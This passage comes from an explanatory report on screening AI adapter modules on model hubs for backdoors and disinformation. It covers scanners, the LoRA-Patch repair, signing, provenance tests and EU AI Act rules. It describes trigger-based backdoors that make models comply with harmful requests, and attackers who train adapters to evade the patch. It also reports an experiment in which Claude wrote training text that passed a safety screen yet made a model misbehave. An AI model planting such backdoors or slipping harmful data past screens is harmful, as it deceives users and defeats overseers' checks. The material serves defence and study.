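The weight scanner measures the size of the adapter's correction in each of 196 places and calculates how much the sizes vary, without running the model. The sizes varied slightly more in backdoored adapters, and on the small model this difference separated all 30 of them from the four clean ones. But the highest clean value was only about 1% below the lowest backdoored one. On the seven-billion-weight model, the scanner's accuracy fell to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's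 rank. One set for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

Neither scanner is likely to detect a slant that has no trigger. The behavioural scanner looks for a sudden change when a phrase appears, but a slanted history module gives the same slanted account with or without the phrase. A tester could adapt this method to vary the subject of a question instead, for instance by asking about the same kind of scandal in two rival parties. The weight scanner relies on clean adapters trained for the same task on nearly the same data. A hub has no such adapters for comparison when a module's whole training collection is slanted.

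### Repairing a suspect adapter

An operator who can't tell whether an adapter has a backdoor may prefer to assume it does. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that takes under 20 seconds to prepare and leaves the base model and the adapter file unchanged. It uses the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. In the paper's tests, backdoored adapters shifted this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. As the model generates text, the patch pushes its activity in the last eight layers back toward the original direction.

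The backdoors in these tests made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The table gives the average success rate of five kinds of attack before and after the patch.

| Base model | Maths adapter | Common-sense adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% → 39% | 74% → 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 40% | 75% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% → 50% | 79% → 71% |

The patch lowered the maths adapters' accuracy by about two points and the common-sense adapters' accuracy by almost nothing. Three older repairs barely reduced the attacks on the maths adapters, so the patch is real progress, but an adapter is hardly safe when attacks still work 40% of the time. The patch was also less effective when the attacker planned for it. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to keep the refusal direction in place while learning the backdoor, the patch cut the attack success rate by an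 average of 21.5%, compared with 55.6% for adapters without this training.

The repair targets the wrong behaviour for a slanted module. A module can misrepresent a war without becoming more willing to explain how to build a bomb, so its refusal direction may never shift. Even if it did, restoring it would leave the false account in place. A module trained on dangerous medical advice might shift the refusal direction, because such training can affect a model's behaviour more widely, but the experiments didn't include one.

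### Finding an image adapter's hidden subject

Sites that host image models have a similar problem with false labels. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that moderators rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures. They cite a study of 221,304 items on Civitai, one such site, which found that about 15% targeted real people.

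Their tool, SCOPE, needs only the adapter and its base model. It uses the adapter's weight changes to find which inputs they respond to most strongly, then assembles prompts from words and phrases that match those inputs. This is fast because it doesn't generate any images. Finally, SCOPE generates images for a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter. It selects a prompt whose images with the adapter resemble one another, recur across the shortlist and differ from the base model's. For an adapter trained on the video-game character Chun-Li, the selected prompt contained the string "chunli" several times.

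Qiu and colleagues measured how far the resulting pictures were from the adapter's true subject, with 0 meaning a perfect match. SCOPE averaged 0.114, while the best competing method without prior knowledge of the subject averaged 0.383. Even a method given example pictures of the subject scored worse than SCOPE, at 0.183. In a separate test of whether an adapter contained a particular subject, SCOPE's prompts gave the right answer 98% of the time.

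SCOPE doesn't depend on a secret trigger, so it comes closer than the backdoor scanners to what a hub needs for slanted modules. With an image adapter, identifying the subject is often enough for a moderator to decide what to do, as when one described as "portrait lighting" turns out to draw one real woman. But a text module about a war may be labeled with its true subject and still misrepresent the war. SCOPE would also need substantial changes to work on text, because it checks its results by comparing pictures.

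### Ten malicious modules in ten thousand

A test that looks accurate in the laboratory can still produce mostly false alarms on a hub, because nearly all modules there are benign. If 10 of 10,000 modules are malicious, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones will flag 9 malicious modules and about 500 benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
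| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The hub gets about 509 alarms, of which 9 are true:

$$\frac{10\times0.9}{10\times0.9+9{,}990\times0.05}=\frac{9}{508.5}\approx1.8\%$$

If a reviewer spends an hour on each flagged module, finding the nine malicious ones takes one person about three months of full-time work. A hub that removed every flagged module would delete 55 honest modules for each malicious one.

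A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, both tests would flag about 8 malicious and 25 honest modules, so roughly one alarm in four would be true. But real tests will often share mistakes. A questionnaire about contested subjects and model diffing may both flag an honest module on abortion because it is about abortion. False alarms would then mainly affect people who publish legitimate modules about politics and medicine.

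For at least half of the alarms to be true, the test could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of honest modules. Even a test that made no mistakes would have to clear about 3,300 honest modules before anyone could be reasonably sure that its error rate was that low. Lelle had four clean adapters for the small model, and a scanner that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still clear all four about one time in sixteen.

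More of the alarms will be correct if the hub tests only modules that already look suspicious, such as those whose traces don't match their labels. If one in ten of these were malicious, two-thirds of the same test's alarms would be correct.

### What to do with a flag

When a test flags a module, the hub should investigate and leave the module online in the meantime, unless the recovered text is plainly dangerous. It could keep the module out of its rankings and recommendations during the review, which would limit the harm from a slanted module and do little damage to an honest publisher flagged by mistake. The reviewer should first check that the test used the correct base model and a threshold for the right rank, since an error in either produces false alarms. They should then run a different kind of test, preferably one that recovers actual claims from the module.

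Someone who knows the subject then has to read those claims. The hub should also send the claims to the publisher and ask for an explanation, because a surprising claim may be correct and newer than the reference source. If the claims are false and the label conceals them, the hub has grounds to act under a rule against deceptive content. If they are true but one-sided, it is probably better to require a more accurate label than to remove the module.

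Hubs should keep some test questions private and change them regularly. The attackers in the LoRA-Patch experiment weakened the defence because they knew what it measured, and a publisher who knew the questions could train a module to answer them well.

A user with a single flagged module has an easier decision. They can wait if a colleague can check its claims. Otherwise, it is usually better to leave the module out, particularly for work on health or elections. A module that passes still deserves some caution, because the test in the example missed one malicious module in ten. A hub that awarded "scanned" badges based on that test would have given them to the missed modules too.

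## What can records of a module's origin prove?

A module's maker can supply evidence of its origin, so users don't have to work everything out from the finished weights. Users would want to know who published the file, whether anyone has altered it, which base model it came from and what data it was trained on. Current tools identify the publisher well, but they are poor at showing what the training data was, which matters most for disinformation.

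Imagine an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B called Child Health Library. Its model card names a well-known children's hospital as the publisher and medical journals as the training data. In fact, a campaign group trained it on articles that exaggerate the dangers of vaccines.

### Who published the file?

The hospital can make this impersonation easy to expose by signing its genuine modules. A digital signature uses two linked keys, which are very long numbers. The publisher keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature for a file. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

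OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies this idea to AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the process:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the module. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file.
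2. The software lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the whole manifest with the private key and saves the signature as a separate file.
3. The user's software recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key.

A key alone doesn't identify anyone, since the campaign group could create one and call it the hospital's. Sigstore, a free signing service, deals with this by linking signatures to online accounts. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account. It also records signatures in a public log. *Sentry* (2025) explains that this log helps any user verify them.

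The user must still know which account to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives an example command in which the user enters the publisher's claimed identity and identity provider. If the campaign group signs from an address that looks like the hospital's, and the user copies that address from the model card, the check will succeed. Signatures could have exposed the false identities behind PoisonGPT and the fake OpenAI page, but only to people who looked up the real publisher's identity elsewhere.

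Tools for signing models are available but still new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still described it as alpha, or early, software. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand when their systems download a model. As long as many honest publishers don't sign their models, a missing signature is no reason to suspect a module.

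Now suppose the campaign group stops pretending to be the hospital and signs Child Health Library under its own name. The signature would pass every check and prove that the group published exactly these files, but it would be no evidence that the module's claims about vaccines are true. The same would apply if Mike Adams signed Enoch.

A genuine signature on a slanted module still has some value. If a newspaper finds that one of the group's modules misleads parents, a hub can identify everything else signed from the same account, and the group can't claim that someone else altered its files. But new accounts are free, so signatures mostly restrain publishers who have a reputation to lose.

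### Has anyone altered it?

A signature also protects a module after publication. An attacker who downloads the hospital's adapter, trains it a little further and uploads the result can't reuse the hospital's signature, because the new file's hash doesn't match the one the hospital signed.

The hashes also stop matching when somebody repackages the module for legitimate reasons. People who run models on their own computers usually quantise them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. Enoch downloaded a quantised file. An operator might merge an adapter into its base model before using it. In either case, the hospital signed a different file from the one the user runs.

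One remedy would be for an outsider to repeat the compression on the signed original and check that the result is identical to the published file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether this is possible for the most popular compressed models on Hugging Face. They examined 198 repositories of files in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. None recorded everything Liu and Tsai considered necessary to repeat the compression, although 148 had a public source for the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the compression).

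The zero is partly a matter of definition, because GGUF has no field for the missing details of the compression software's build. A checker can sometimes guess them. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one. They then copied the published files' exact recipe for which parts to compress most, and controlled how the software rounds when it multiplies and adds. With both changes, they reproduced seven of the eight, bit for bit, on a standard PC processor.

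Some processors round once after a multiplication and an addition, while others round after each step. This can change the four-bit value that the software assigns to a weight. The difference had almost no effect on quality in the model tested, but two honest people could produce files with different hashes. Without a record of the settings, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

Suppose a volunteer compresses the hospital's genuine module and posts the smaller file. The volunteer can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer can sign a tampered copy just as validly. They propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of the inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the compression. Until that is common, a careful operator can download the signed original and compress it themselves.

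Even an exact rebuild would prove only that the compression was done honestly. If the original weights contain the campaign group's account of vaccines, the rebuild will reproduce it.

### Which base model did it come from?

Publishers often don't name the base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% had a tag naming their base model. Some of the others may have no base because they were trained from scratch. Missing tags matter for security because model diffing needs the correct base for comparison, and because a module can inherit faults from its base.

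An adapter file usually lists its base model, but a complete specialist model or an already merged adapter is harder to trace. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test that only requires sending prompts. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged, and the test relies on this.

The tester writes a set of $T$ short, random prompts with no obvious continuation, so "To be or not to" would be a bad choice. The software gives each prompt $x_j$ to the suspected parent $f$ and the suspected child $g$, and records how often they produce the same next token:

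$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester repeats the comparison with several control models that are not the parent. The tester concludes that there is a family link only if the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with each control.

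For example, suppose Child Health Library comes as a merged model and agrees with Llama-3.1-8B on 620 of 1,000 prompts, but with the closest control on 380. Chance would typically move the gap by about two percentage points, so a 24-point gap is strong evidence that the module came from Llama.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with up to four billion weights. When it reported a link, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. The test can miss a link if the model has been heavily retrained or if its publisher disguises its answers. The researchers evaluated it mainly against publishers who weren't trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer and broadly similar test, also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid detection.

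A base model's developer can also test whether a suspect model was derived from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that relies on models remembering text from late in their training better than text from early on. The developer, who knows the order of the training examples, measures whether the suspect model predicts the later ones better. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the probability of seeing a pattern that strong by chance was around one in 100 million or lower.

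None of these tests can distinguish the hospital's Llama module from the campaign group's, since both come from Llama. They could reveal more about a module's recent ancestors. If somebody made a health module by training Enoch a little further and left Adams's name off the model card, a lineage test might find the connection. Enoch came from a Mistral model, so the tester would need other versions of that Mistral model as controls. Otherwise the test might detect only that the module and Enoch both descend from the Mistral model.

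### What data trained it?

Few adapter publishers disclose enough to answer this. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, surveyed 311 adapters and give a headline figure of 89%. Their introduction is confusingly worded and seems to include adapters trained directly on public datasets in that figure, but the table in their appendix excludes them.

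| Training data | Adapters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 221 | 71% |
| Based on public data, but changed in ways the publisher didn't disclose | 55 | 18% |
| Fully public | 35 | 11% |

89% of the publishers did not fully disclose their training data. Disclosure is also rare among models in general. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models had a tag naming a training dataset, though some publishers may describe their data elsewhere on the model card. Many publishers have good reasons for keeping their data private, such as patient confidentiality.

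An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, licence and file hashes. It is meant to make this information easier to find and compare. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these lists automatically from Hugging Face pages. On average they scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.70. The part that depends on the model card scored lowest, averaging 19.51%.

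A bill of materials can also be complete but false. Software that builds one for Child Health Library from its model card would copy the card's false claim, "medical journals", into the data field. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif notes that the two main formats record a model's lineage without any cryptographic means of checking it. Under the proposal, the people responsible for each stage, from training data to final answer, would sign a record that refers to the previous stage's record. The proposal is one person's draft and not yet a standard.

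### Proving which data went in

A signed list of what went into a module would still depend on the signer's honesty. Stronger evidence requires either trusted hardware that records the training process or someone who repeats it.

AICert, the tool that Mithril Security was developing when it published PoisonGPT, uses trusted hardware. The publisher trains the module on a rented computer with a security chip. The chip signs hashes of the software and the training data, and the resulting certificate links them to a hash of the finished weights. A user who has the same data can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. The user must trust the chip, the company renting out the computer and the software that computes the hashes, but doesn't have to trust the publisher.

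A hash does not reveal what a file contains. Anyone could confirm by comparing hashes that the hospital trained its module on a public collection of journal articles, if it did. But if the campaign group trained on a private archive, its certificate would prove only that it used some particular archive. That could still help an investigator later, because if the group handed over a cleaner archive, it would not match the hash.

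Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the idea of a "Proof-of-Training-Data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The publisher gives a verifier the training data in the order the model saw it, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It can't demand an exact match, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

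A model tends to predict a document unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can also test a saved copy of the model on the text that the publisher says was used just before the copy was saved. If the copy shows no such improvement, the publisher probably trained the model on something else. The researchers also have the publisher commit in advance to the random starting point of training, which makes it harder to invent a convincing history afterwards.

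Repeating only a sample of the training saves work, but the verifier can miss false articles. If a publisher hides them in one of 100 stretches of training and the verifier repeats five chosen at random, it has a 5% chance of repeating that stretch. The memory test may help check the stretches it doesn't repeat. Small modules train quickly, so the verifier could instead repeat all of the training. A hub wouldn't have the resources to do this for every upload, but it could for a few popular health modules.

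Repeating the training would expose the campaign group if it falsely claimed to have used medical journals, because training on those journals would produce a noticeably different module. If the group handed over its real articles, the module would pass the check, and somebody would then have to judge the articles themselves. Chen and colleagues note that adapters have no formal certification procedure or vetting authority, so no one is currently responsible for doing this.

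### Why disclosed data can still mislead

Even if a publisher shares its training data, there may be too much for reviewers to read. A knowledge card trained on 10 billion tokens would have a training set of roughly 7.5 billion words. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 250 years to finish it. Reviewers would have to rely on samples and on software that screens the text.

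Screening software can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training text for a small research model as a stress test. After enough attempts, Claude produced text that passed the safety screen but still made the model misbehave. The researchers were testing for a different kind of harm, so this doesn't show that disinformation would pass as easily. But a calm article that exaggerates a vaccine's side effects would give a screen for dangerous content even less to detect.

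Adding harmless text to harmful text doesn't reliably make the mixture safe either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that some altered data had little effect on small models by itself but created a backdoor when combined with certain clean data. A reviewer who examined each dataset separately could approve both and miss their combined effect.

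Disclosure is more useful for identifying sources. A list of the websites a module learned from might reveal a one-sided selection of true facts in a minute, while testing the finished module is a poor way to discover it. If most of Child Health Library's text came from three anti-vaccine sites, a parent wouldn't need to read the articles to be wary. Model diffing can partly check such a list by showing when a module learned about a subject that the declared sources barely cover.

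### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including providers of free and open-source models, to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must describe the main sources, such as public datasets, private datasets and text scraped from the web. It must also name the top 10% of scraped web domains, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

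Such a summary would be very useful for Child Health Library, but the law almost certainly doesn't require one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The threshold is only a guide, because a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile, and a larger one can fall outside the rules if it does only a narrow job. Parliament and member states amended the Act in 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave $10^{23}$ as the threshold at the end of July.

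The guidelines estimate the number of operations $C$ from the number of weights $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$C\approx 6PD$$

Training a knowledge card with 1.3 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes about $6\times1.3\times10^9\times10^{10}=7.8\times10^{19}$ operations. The threshold is nearly 1,300 times higher.

Under a separate rule, people who modify someone else's model generally become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of $10^{25}$ for one of the most powerful models, which carry extra duties.

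| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Adapter for an eight-billion-weight model, 20 million tokens | about $9.6\times10^{17}$ |
| Knowledge card, 10 billion tokens | $7.8\times10^{19}$ |
| Substitute threshold for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | $3.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ |

Planting a false claim also takes far less text than the one-third rule would require. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights the same, so $P$ cancels out and the modifier would need more than a third as many tokens as the original training. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is more than five trillion. Slocum and colleagues usually needed one to five million tokens to plant a false claim, at most a millionth of that amount.

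The Commission deliberately set the computing threshold high so that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't require a lot of paperwork, and it expects few modifications to reach it at present. This is sensible for a hobbyist teaching a model to write recipes, but the amount of computing used to train a module is a poor guide to how badly it can mislead people about vaccines.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a smaller modification. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as suggesting that the original provider remains responsible even if it had no part in the change. The firm sees an exception when someone markets the modified model under their own name or trademark. Without that exception, Meta would be responsible for an adapter it has never seen. The campaign group might become responsible under the exception by publishing Child Health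 Library under its own name, but that seems hard to reconcile with the one-third rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification and the data used for it. That limit would do little harm here, because the added data is what a user of a health module needs to know about. The European Commission's (2025) summary template also has a field where modifiers name the model they started from.

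Other duties in the Act apply to finished AI systems. Mayer Brown lists duties to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A parent would learn from these notices that a machine wrote the advice, but not that it came from a stranger's module.

A hub could use the Commission's template to make publishers of health and political modules of any size name their sources. If the campaign group left its anti-vaccine sites off the form, the hub could remove the module for a false declaration without deciding whether vaccines are safe.
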